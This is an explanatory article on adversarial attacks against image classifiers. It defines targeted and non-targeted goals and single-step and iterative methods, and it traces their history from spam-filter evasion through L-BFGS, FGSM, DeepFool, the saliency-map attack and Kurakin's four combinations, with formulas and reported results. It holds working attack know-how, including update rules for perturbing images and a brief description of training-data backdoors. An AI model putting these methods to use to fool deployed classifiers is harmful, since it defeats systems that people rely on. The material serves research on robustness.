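# Targeted and Non-Targeted, Single-Step and Iterative Adversarial Attacks on Image Classifiers

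## What makes an attack targeted or non-targeted, single-step or iterative

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change to an image, usually too slight for a person to notice, that makes the classifier assign the image to the wrong class. Researchers group these attacks by their goal and by how they compute the change. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a specific wrong answer chosen in advance. A single-step attack computes the change once and applies it all at once, while an iterative attack makes many small changes and recalculates the direction after each. Either goal can be combined with either method. The four combinations differ in how much computation they need and how often they succeed, and a classifier that withstands one may fail badly against another.

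### What an image classifier computes

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of h by w pixels has hw of them, and a colour picture three times as many, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Papers state these values either as whole numbers from 0 to 255 or on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network turns the list, x, into one raw score for each of its K classes. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which researchers treat as probabilities, as Carlini and Wagner explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016):

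$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier's answer, f(x), is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

Suppose a network with three classes, cat, dog and truck, produces the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph of a cat. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network correctly classifies the photograph as a cat. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, which here is 1. The classification is correct when the margin is positive, so an attacker who wants any mistake needs to push it below zero.

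Training requires a single number for how wrong the network is on an image. This is the loss, and the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to a class y:

$$J(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

For the cat photograph the loss is 0.41 if y is "cat" and 2.41 if y is "truck". To train the network, a developer calculates how the loss varies with the network's parameters and adjusts them to bring it down. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and calculates how the loss varies with the pixels. The result, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, has one entry per pixel value: the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. Computing it takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble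 of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out in terms of the logits:

$$\nabla_x J(x,y) = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

With "cat" as y, the weights are −0.33 on the cat logit, 0.24 on dog and 0.09 on truck. Moving the pixels along this gradient lowers the cat score and raises the other two, with more weight on dog. If the network's probability for the true class is almost 1, every weight is almost 0, and computer arithmetic can round the whole gradient to zero. The attack then has no direction to move in, even when adversarial images lie close by. This is one form of gradient masking, and Croce and Hein found that much of one published defence's apparent robustness came from it.

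### How far the image may move

Without a limit, the attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a truck. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, ε, and a norm to measure it. Under the L∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value, regardless of how many values change. Under the L2 norm, it is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Turning one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white has size 1 under either norm. Shifting every value of a 32-by-32 colour image by 8/255, a common budget in experiments, has size 0.03 under L∞ and about 1.7 under L2. An L∞ budget therefore suits faint changes across the whole image, while an L2 budget also allows a strong change to a few pixels.

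Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no such norm matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to say which is best. Sensible budgets still have a firm upper limit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image plain grey, and then no classifier can do better than guess.

An attacker can pose the search in two forms. In the fixed-budget form, the attacker looks for the highest loss within the budget:

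$$\max_{x' \in [0,1]^d} J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\| \leq \varepsilon$$

In the smallest-change form, the attacker looks for the nearest image on which the classifier makes the desired kind of error. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, write this with a set T of answers that count as success:

$$\min_{x' \in [0,1]^d} \|x' - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \in T$$

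The fixed-budget form shows only whether the attack fools the classifier on each image at ε. The smallest-change form gives a distance for each image, and these distances determine the share of images fooled at every budget. This form requires a harder search because the condition f(x′) ∈ T either holds or fails, so it provides no useful gradient. Attackers commonly replace the condition with a loss and minimise a weighted sum of loss and distance.

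### Any wrong class, or one chosen class

The two goals differ formally only in T. Let y be the true class and t ≠ y a class the attacker has chosen. For a non-targeted attack, T contains every class except y, so the attack succeeds when f(x′) ≠ y. For a targeted attack, T contains only t, so the attack succeeds when f(x′) = t. Carlini and Wagner stated the same two conditions a decade before Zhang and colleagues.

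An answer other than y has to be one of the remaining K−1 classes. The images that satisfy a non-targeted attacker therefore form the union of K−1 sets, one for each possible target:

$$\{x' : f(x') \neq y\} = \bigcup_{t \neq y} \{x' : f(x') = t\}$$

Any image that meets a targeted goal also meets the non-targeted one, so an ideal non-targeted attack succeeds wherever a targeted attack with the same budget does. With K classes, there are K−1 possible wrong labels, and the smallest change that causes an error is the smallest one needed to reach any of them. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, a non-targeted attack succeeds if it produces any of 999 wrong labels. Carlini and Wagner describe a non-targeted attack as a faster, often less accurate way of running every targeted attack and keeping the result closest to the original image. The two goals are the same when there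 are only two classes. For example, a malware detector can misclassify a malicious file only as benign.

The argument concerns ideal attacks, and a real search can miss an error that exists. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. The "image" is a single number, the classifier is linear with three classes, and the attacker may move the number by up to ε in either direction. Moving left can make one wrong class score higher than the true class. Moving right brings the other wrong class closer to the true class, but never above it. A non-targeted search that reduces the margin moves left or right depending on where it starts, and if it moves right, it finds no error. It fails half the time from one random start and a quarter of the time from two. Two targeted searches, one for each wrong class, always find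 the error. On random linear classifiers with three classes, the two-start search succeeded in 96.16% of the cases where an error existed, and the pair of targeted searches succeeded in all of them.

The two goals also require changing the image in different directions. A non-targeted attack on the cat photograph raises the loss for "cat", which favours dog, the easiest mistake. An attack aimed at "truck" lowers the loss for "truck" instead. By the gradient formula, it puts a weight of 0.91 on raising the truck logit, 0.67 on lowering cat and 0.24 on lowering dog, since dog now competes with the target.

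In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) observed that non-targeted attacks on ImageNet can produce easy but uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. They used targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen class, to produce errors such as mistaking a dog for an aeroplane.

### One gradient or many

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines a one-step method as one that produces its image after computing only one gradient, and an iterative method as one that applies many gradient updates.

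A gradient gives the slope of the loss at the image where the attacker computed it. A single-step attack treats that slope as constant and moves all the way to the edge of the budget. Because the slope changes along the way, the resulting image can be much less effective than the gradient predicted. An iterative attack moves a fraction of the distance, computes a new gradient at the new image and moves again. After each step, it resets any pixel value outside the budget to the nearest limit. Each gradient requires a forward and a backward pass, so ten steps take about ten times as much computation as one.

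*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) distinguishes single-step from iterative attacks only by whether they perform their computation once or repeatedly. Attacks of 10 steps and of 1,000 steps both count as iterative. So do attacks that work without a gradient and estimate a direction from the network's outputs, as long as they update the estimate along the way.

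A single-step attack is a special case of an iterative attack, one that takes a single full-length step. A well-run iterative attack should therefore do at least as well as a single-step one on the classifier whose gradients the attacker uses. Carlini and colleagues use this to check experiments, because an iterative attack that does worse probably contains a mistake.

### What a defender may assume

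A threat model specifies which attacker a defence should withstand. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) follows the usual practice of defining it by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Whether an attack is targeted or non-targeted is part of the attacker's goals, and a defender can choose which to assume. For example, the maker of a malware detector may care only about malicious files that pass as benign and ignore benign files flagged as malicious, provided the maker states this assumption. The defender can also assume a perturbation budget, which is one of the attacker's capabilities.

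The number of gradient steps does not belong in the threat model, because it describes how the attacker runs the search, on hardware that the defender does not control. Carlini and colleagues argue that few reasonable threat models would let an attacker compute 100 steps but not 1,000. Relying on a defence that holds only against single-step attacks in effect means assuming that the attacker will stop early.

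Some surveys mix the attacker's goal with the attack method. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, list "attack computation" as one of six axes of the threat model, alongside the attacker's knowledge. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, treat the attacker's strategy separately from goals and knowledge, which is safer. Machado and colleagues also classify projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard iterative attack, as targeted, although it can pursue either goal, and the iterative least-likely-class method as non-targeted, although it is designed to aim at one class.

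An attacker's knowledge of the model sets some limits on computation. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send it images and look at the outputs, which may include confidence scores or only the final label. An operator can cap the number of queries, so it is fair to assume that a black-box attacker has a query limit. The attacker can still compute any number of gradient steps on their own surrogate model. The attack then depends on transfer, which *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) defines as the ability of images made on the surrogate to fool the model under attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend the white-box assumption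 for evaluation, since robustness against an attacker who knows everything implies robustness against one who knows less.

### Why success rates do not compare across goals

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that meet the attack's goal, so its definition depends on whether the attack is targeted. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) define it for non-targeted attacks as the share of images that the classifier gives any label other than the true one, and for targeted attacks as the share that it assigns to the target class. They attack only images that the classifier originally classified correctly.

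Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget. Clean accuracy and the success rate of a non-targeted attack are enough to calculate it. If a classifier gets 80% of clean images right and a non-targeted attack makes it misclassify three-quarters of those, robust accuracy is 20%. A targeted success rate is not enough, because an image misclassified as something other than the target counts as a failed attack even though the classifier got it wrong. A weak attack misses errors that a stronger one would find, so, as Gowal and colleagues note, measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure.

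An attack's non-targeted success rate can be much higher than its targeted success rate. If an attack reduced a 1,000-class classifier to random guessing, the rates would be 99.9% and 0.1%, respectively. Experiments show similar gaps. Su and colleagues ran the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the standard single-step attack, against 18 ImageNet classifiers with randomly chosen targets. It reached the target on fewer than 3% of images in every setting, and a larger budget lowered the targeted rate but not the non-targeted rate. An iterative version with only ten steps often reached its targets on all 18 models. Comparing FGSM's targeted rate with an iterative attack's non-targeted rate therefore would not show how much of the difference came from the extra steps and how much from the easier goal.

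*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a team in a 2017 contest that used ten iterations to make targeted images on one model, then tested them on others. The images worked to some extent as non-targeted attacks, lowering the other models' accuracy, but failed as targeted attacks because those models assigned almost none of them to the intended class.

Even two targeted success rates may not be comparable, because the rate depends heavily on the target class. Carlini and Wagner report separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. Definitions of non-targeted rates also vary. For example, the "fooling rate" in Akhtar and Mian counts every image whose label changes, including images the classifier had already misclassified.

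Kurakin and colleagues give a method for each of the four combinations. Their least-likely-class methods target the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability for the clean image.

| | Non-targeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| **Single-step** | Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | One-step least-likely-class method |
| **Iterative** | Basic iterative method (BIM) | Iterative least-likely-class method |

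## 2004 to 2015: the first attacks and the first classifications

Researchers fooled spam filters with altered inputs about a decade before they did the same to image networks. NIST traces attacks of this kind back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. It dates the first adversarial examples for the linear classifiers in spam filters to 2004, with papers by Dalvi and colleagues and by Lowd and Meek. Security researchers also drew up the first classifications of attacks, but they used "targeted" differently from how image researchers use it now.

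### Two meanings of "targeted"

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorted attacks on learning systems by three properties. Influence is whether the attacker tampers with the training data or only probes the finished system. Security violation is the kind of harm. An integrity attack makes the system accept intrusions as normal, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. Specificity is a scale from targeted attacks, which concern one particular input or a small set of them, to indiscriminate attacks, which concern a very general class of inputs, such as any intrusion the system will miss.

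Their running example is a detector that labels each event on a computer network as normal or as an intrusion. An attack is targeted if the attacker needs to get one particular exploit past the detector, and indiscriminate if any exploit will do. With only two classes, each event has only one possible wrong label, so a classification of attacks did not need a separate category for which wrong output the attacker wants. Barreno and colleagues later applied a taxonomy of attacks to SpamBayes, a popular spam filter, in *The Security of Machine Learning* (2010). Ordinary spam filters also choose between two main answers.

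An attacker of an image classifier usually starts from a given photograph and alters only that photograph, so nearly every image attack is at the targeted end of the 2006 scale, and the scale no longer separates one attack from another. A classifier with ten or a thousand classes can also be wrong in many ways, some much harder to cause than others, and "targeted" came to describe the attacker's choice among these wrong answers.

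The two senses are independent, as some attacks in NIST's catalogue illustrate. A universal perturbation is a single change that causes errors on most images it is added to. It is indiscriminate in the 2006 sense, and non-targeted in the modern sense if any error will do. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training images that carry a small patch and a false label, and the trained classifier assigns any image with the patch to the class the attacker chose. This attack is also indiscriminate in its choice of inputs, but it is targeted in the modern sense.

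### 2013: the L-BFGS attack

In 2013, two groups independently used gradient-based optimisation to attack classifiers. According to NIST, Biggio and colleagues attacked classifiers that labelled inputs malicious or benign, by pushing the score as far as possible towards benign. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) attacked deep networks with many classes in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which introduced the term "adversarial examples".

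Szegedy and colleagues posed the search in its smallest-change form, with a chosen class t. Because they could not solve it directly, they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change, r, and the loss:

$$\min_{r} \; c\,\|r\| + J(x+r,\,t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^d$$

The constant c weights the size of the change against the loss for the target class. A very large c keeps the best r close to zero, so the label stays the same, while a very small c changes the image more than is needed to reach the target class. The attacker therefore repeats the minimisation for different values of c. Szegedy and colleagues describe this as a search for the smallest c that works, which is puzzling because a smaller c permits a larger change. Carlini and Wagner describe the aim more clearly as finding the c that gives the adversarial image closest to the original. Their own later attack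 keeps the weighted sum and changes the loss.

Szegedy and colleagues ran L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno), a general-purpose minimisation algorithm, for each value of c. At each iteration, L-BFGS computes a gradient, compares it with the last few to estimate how the slope is changing, and uses that estimate to choose a step. They used a box-constrained version, which keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The attack therefore has two levels of iteration, since it tries several values of c for each image and computes many gradients for each c. It would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, but a neural network's loss generally is not, so the result is an approximation.

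Szegedy and colleagues made AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, label randomly chosen photographs of other things as ostriches. They measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel value, which is the L2 size of the change divided by the square root of the number of values. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps between black and white.

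They also tested six small models on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits in 28-by-28 greyscale images. The average distortion needed to reduce a model's accuracy to 0% ranged from 0.058, for a network with two hidden layers, to 0.14, for a linear classifier trained with an extreme penalty on large weights. This measure is non-targeted because any wrong answer counts, although the method itself is designed to produce a chosen class. The paper's abstract also describes the attack as maximising the network's error, which would make it non-targeted.

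Random noise did far less damage than adversarial distortion. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the two-layer network, which had misclassified every image under an adversarial distortion of 0.058. Even noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left accuracy at 51%. Adversarial images therefore lie in particular directions that random sampling rarely finds.

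### 2014: one step from a linear approximation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a much cheaper way of finding such a direction, in part because L-BFGS was too slow for generating adversarial images during training. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss as if it were linear around the clean image. Write g for the gradient of the loss at x, and η for the change to the image. Then

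$$J(x+\eta,\,y) \approx J(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i\,\eta_i$$

Under an L∞ budget, each η_i may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, regardless of what happens to the other pixel values. Each term of the sum can therefore be at most ε|g_i|. It reaches that maximum when the pixel value moves the full distance ε in the direction of its gradient: up if g_i is positive, down if g_i is negative. Since no pixel value uses up another's allowance, doing this for all of them at once gives the largest possible sum, ε times the sum of the |g_i|. That is the FGSM image:

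$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

For an image with three pixel values, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.01) and a budget of 0.1 per pixel, the sign step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The linear approximation predicts that this step raises the loss by 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.071. A step proportional to the gradient within the same budget is (0.1, −0.04, 0.002), with a predicted rise of about 0.058. The sign step does better because it changes every pixel by the full 0.1, even those that have little effect on the loss. If a pixel value would leave the range from 0 to 1, the attacker stops it at the limit, and the step is still the best one available for a linear loss.

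FGSM uses the sign function because it limits the perturbation's L∞ norm. An L2 limit applies to the combined change across all pixel values, and the best step for a linear loss is then proportional to the gradient. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software library of attacks, omits the sign function from its FGSM formula. Implementing the formula as printed would produce a different attack, with a perturbation whose size depends on how steep the loss is.

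FGSM is non-targeted because it raises the loss for the true class without specifying which class should replace it. Goodfellow and colleagues reported the following results. The error rate is the share of adversarial images that the classifier got wrong, and confidence is the average probability it gave to its wrong answers. CIFAR-10 is a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

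| Data | Classifier | ε | Error rate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softmax classifier without hidden layers | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

On MNIST, a budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, which is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, so people can still read the altered digits easily. The CIFAR-10 figure applies to images that they had rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not directly comparable with a budget on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Their best-known demonstration, on ImageNet, used a far smaller ε of 0.007, about one step of an 8-bit pixel value, and still changed the label that the GoogLeNet network gave to a photograph.

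The linear approximation does not weaken the attack on logistic regression, which separates two classes with a single weighted sum of the pixels. The loss always rises or falls with that sum, so the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere. A single step therefore finds the most damaging image within the budget, and more steps cannot improve on it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25.

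### How far the linear explanation holds

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because of linearity, not the extreme non-linearity of deep networks that researchers had suspected earlier. They reasoned that a weighted sum over many pixels can change a great deal even if each pixel changes only slightly. With n pixel values and weights of average size m, the sign step shifts the sum by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels while ε stays the same.

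A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.001, a sign step with ε = 0.007 shifts the weighted sum by about 1.05. Changing each value by the same amount but with random signs typically shifts the sum by about 0.003, because most of the contributions cancel. The sign step's effect is larger by a factor of about 388, the square root of the number of values, which explains why random noise was weak in the 2013 experiments. Unlike an account based on non-linearity, this argument also explains why simple linear classifiers are vulnerable.

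Deep networks may not be linear enough for this to be the full explanation. Many are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions and the output is a different linear function of the pixels in each. If the linear explanation were right, a clean image and its FGSM counterpart should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the two images lie in different regions, and that the path between them is significantly more non-linear than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

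That is strong evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' original explanation, but FGSM can work even if that explanation is wrong. The attack only needs the gradient to point in a direction that is harmful overall, even if the slope changes several times along the way.

### 2015: DeepFool and repeated linearisation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, kept the linear approximation but recomputed it after every step. They wanted to measure how far each image is from the nearest misclassified input, so their attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error and needs no ε.

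It starts from an exact result for a linear classifier with two classes. If the score is w·x + b and its sign gives the class, the points with a score of zero form a flat boundary. The shortest way to the boundary is straight towards it:

$$r = -\frac{w \cdot x + b}{\|w\|_2^2}\; w$$

With more classes, there is one such boundary between the classifier's original answer, ŷ, and each other class k. For every k, DeepFool computes the gap between the two logits and the gradient of their difference:

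$$\Delta_k = z_{\hat y} - z_k, \qquad v_k = \nabla_x\,(z_k - z_{\hat y})$$

If the network were linear, the boundary with class k would lie at a distance of Δ_k / ‖v_k‖₂. DeepFool picks the class with the smallest distance and moves to its estimated boundary, a step of

$$r = \frac{\Delta_k}{\|v_k\|_2^2}\; v_k$$

DeepFool then recomputes the gaps and gradients at the new image, and may pick a different class. It stops when the label changes. Because the steps tend to end exactly on a boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the total change by 2% to move the image across.

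The nearest class is not always the one with the second-highest score. Suppose a photograph has the logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, so the gaps are 1 and 2. If the difference between dog and cat changes at a rate of 1 per unit of distance, and the difference between truck and cat at a rate of 4, then the dog boundary is at distance 1 and the truck boundary at distance 0.5. DeepFool would therefore step toward the truck boundary. Although DeepFool is non-targeted, it compares all the possible targets at every step, which requires a gradient for each class.

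Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared three attacks by the average ratio of the perturbation's L2 norm to the image's L2 norm. For FGSM, they used the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of the images. The running times are for one image.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
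| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | – |

DeepFool usually changed the label in fewer than three iterations. It found slightly smaller changes than L-BFGS in a small fraction of the time. It took five to ten times as long as FGSM, but its changes were about five times smaller on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in the table and about 25 times smaller on GoogLeNet. On LeNet, the FGSM change was as large as the image.

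The comparison exaggerates the benefit of the extra steps, however. FGSM is designed for the L∞ norm and does badly when the measure is L2. It also applied the same ε to every image, whereas DeepFool stopped as soon as each image crossed a boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues removed the first of these disadvantages in a second test, with an L∞ version of DeepFool. Its step is

$$r = \frac{\Delta_k}{\|v_k\|_1}\;\mathrm{sign}(v_k)$$

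This is a sign step like FGSM's, but the attack calculates its length from the gap. On four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, FGSM's changes were then only about two to three times as large as DeepFool's. FGSM's single step also failed to fool the network on some images in some datasets, even with a very large ε.

DeepFool takes the nearest boundary at each step without looking further ahead, so it may miss the smallest change that would alter the classifier's answer, and the distances it reports are upper bounds on the size of that change. It also tries to change the classifier's original answer even when that answer is wrong, so restoring the correct label to a misclassified photograph counts as a success. GoogLeNet misclassified 31.3% of the clean ImageNet photographs in this experiment.

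### Four goals and a map of pixels

In the same month as DeepFool, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, classified attacks on deep networks by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker knows. They listed four goals, in order of increasing difficulty:

- **Confidence reduction:** lower the probability that the network gives to its answer.
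- **Misclassification:** change the answer to any other class.
- **Targeted misclassification:** produce some input that the network assigns to a chosen class.
- **Source/target misclassification:** make the network assign a particular input to a chosen class.

Confidence reduction leaves the label unchanged, so it would not count as a success in most later work. Researchers now call misclassification a non-targeted attack. The other two goals differ in where the attacker starts. In targeted misclassification, the attacker can start from any input. Papernot and colleagues give the example of images that look like noise to people but that a network confidently labels as a television. They put the L-BFGS attack under source/target misclassification, which combines the 2006 sense of "targeted", a particular input, with the modern sense, a particular output. In later papers on image classifiers,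 "targeted attack" usually refers to this fourth goal.

The second axis ranks attackers by knowledge, from those who have the training data and the network's architecture and parameters to those who have only a collection of inputs and outputs. Their classification does not use the number of steps.

Papernot and colleagues also designed an attack for the fourth goal, one that changes few pixels and changes them strongly. It computes how each of the network's outputs responds to each pixel. Write F_j for the output for class j, and for each pixel i let

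$$a_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Brightening a pixel helps the attacker if it raises the target's output (a_i is positive) and lowers the others in total (b_i is negative). The saliency map gives every pixel a score on this basis:

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i < 0 \text{ or } b_i > 0 \\ a_i\,|b_i| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

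The attack changes the pixels with the highest scores, recomputes the map, and repeats until the network predicts the target class or the number of changed pixels reaches the attacker's limit. It uses a second map, with the signs reversed, to find pixels to darken.

Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack looks for pairs that meet them together. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but their sums, 4.5 and −5.9, do. The example makes sense only if F stands for raw scores. If F stood for probabilities, which add up to one, a and b would always be equal and opposite.

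On LeNet and MNIST, the attack reached the target class 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784. Each image took less than a second. In one trial, Papernot and colleagues started from a blank image and had the attack brighten pixels until the network classified the image as a chosen digit, repeating this for each digit. The results for 0, 2, 3 and 5 were recognisable as those digits.

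The success rate is impressive for a targeted attack, but it does not show whether the method is better or worse than FGSM, because the two limit changes differently. FGSM changes every pixel by a limited amount, while this attack could take a chosen pixel all the way from black to white, leaving visible specks. The search for pairs also takes far more computation as images grow. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, and a 224-by-224 colour image has about 11 billion pairs of values. Papernot and colleagues saw no reason for the method to perform worse on larger networks, but they tested it on small images.

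### The vocabulary since 2015

The two goals now have several pairs of names. "Untargeted" and "non-targeted" mean the same thing, and some security researchers prefer "error-generic" for an attack meant to cause any error and "error-specific" for one meant to cause a particular error. In face recognition, where the classes are people, the usual terms are "dodging" and "impersonation". Sharif and colleagues demonstrated both with printed eyeglass frames that, according to NIST, let the wearer evade a recognition system or pass as someone else.

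*Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey by Yuan and colleagues, classifies attacks by "specificity" (targeted or non-targeted) and "attack frequency" (one-time or iterative). The survey uses "targeted" in the modern sense and presents the L-BFGS attack as a solution to the general targeted problem. An online textbook from eCampusOntario credits Yuan and colleagues for its account of specificity but still uses the older sense of "targeted". It contrasts the term with "indiscriminate" and describes a targeted attack as one that concentrates on a particular case, such as legitimate emails that the attacker wants a filter to reject.

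Both senses also appear in the taxonomy that NIST published in March 2025. For evasion attacks, which alter the input to a trained model, NIST follows the modern usage and defines "targeted" and "untargeted" by the output the attacker wants. Its opening description of evasion, however, covers only changing a classification to a class the attacker chooses, which is a targeted attack. For poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training, NIST keeps the 2006 sense. "Targeted poisoning" changes the model's answers on a few selected samples, whereas availability poisoning degrades its answers indiscriminately.

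NIST classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These categories don't separate single-step from iterative attacks. NIST mentions the difference only when describing individual methods, where it says that FGSM performs a single iteration and that other methods perform several.

On 9 November 2026 NIST released a draft successor, open for comment until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) again classifies attacks by learning method, stage of attack, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Its abstract does not list computation as a dimension. "Evasion" and "data poisoning" are still keywords, but the emphasis has moved away from image classifiers. NIST (2026) said the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which take their own actions to carry out tasks, and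 added a separate index for them.

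## 2016: the four combinations compared on ImageNet

By the end of 2015 there were several ways to attack an image classifier, but comparisons between them, such as DeepFool against FGSM, changed several things at once. Two 2016 papers by Kurakin and colleagues allowed a cleaner comparison. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (July) extended FGSM to multiple steps and then adapted this iterative attack to target a chosen class. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (November) added a one-step attack that targets a chosen class, completing the four combinations. All four attacks use cross-entropy, an L∞ budget and a sign step, so they differ only in goal and number of steps.

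These were among the first side-by-side tests of all four combinations on ImageNet. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, November 2016) also ran single-step and iterative attacks, each in targeted and non-targeted versions. Its iterative attack used Adam, a general-purpose optimiser, rather than simply repeating the single-step attack.

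### The four update rules

FGSM raises the loss for the true class y by adding ε sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)) to the image. The one-step target-class method instead makes one move that lowers the loss for a chosen class t:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,t)\big)$$

The minus sign appears because a lower loss for t means a higher probability for t. Kurakin and colleagues set t to either a random class or the least likely class. Unlike FGSM, neither version needs the true label. This matters when a developer trains a network on the perturbed images, because the network can learn to read the label from FGSM's changes.

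The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the FGSM move with a small step size, α:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_n,y)\big)\Big)$$

The iterative least-likely-class method repeats the targeted move:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_n - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_n,t)\big)\Big)$$

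Here t remains the class that was least likely on the clean image, even though the probabilities change as the attack proceeds.

The clipping function keeps each pixel value v within the budget and within the range of an 8-bit image:

$$\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}(v) = \min\{255,\; x+\varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x-\varepsilon,\; v\}\}$$

With ε = 16, a pixel value of 100 can end up anywhere from 84 to 116, and a value of 250 anywhere from 234 to 255.

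Both iterative methods used α = 1, the smallest change an 8-bit pixel value can make. The number of iterations was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 5 steps at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. Kurakin and colleagues chose this rule by judgement, to let the image reach the limit of ε without requiring too much computation. At ε = 16, a pixel value needs 16 of its 20 steps to reach the limit. Each step back has to be offset by a step forward, so a value that takes more than two steps back ends short of the limit. FGSM moves every value by the full ε unless it reaches 0 or 255 first. This difference became important when the researchers printed the images.

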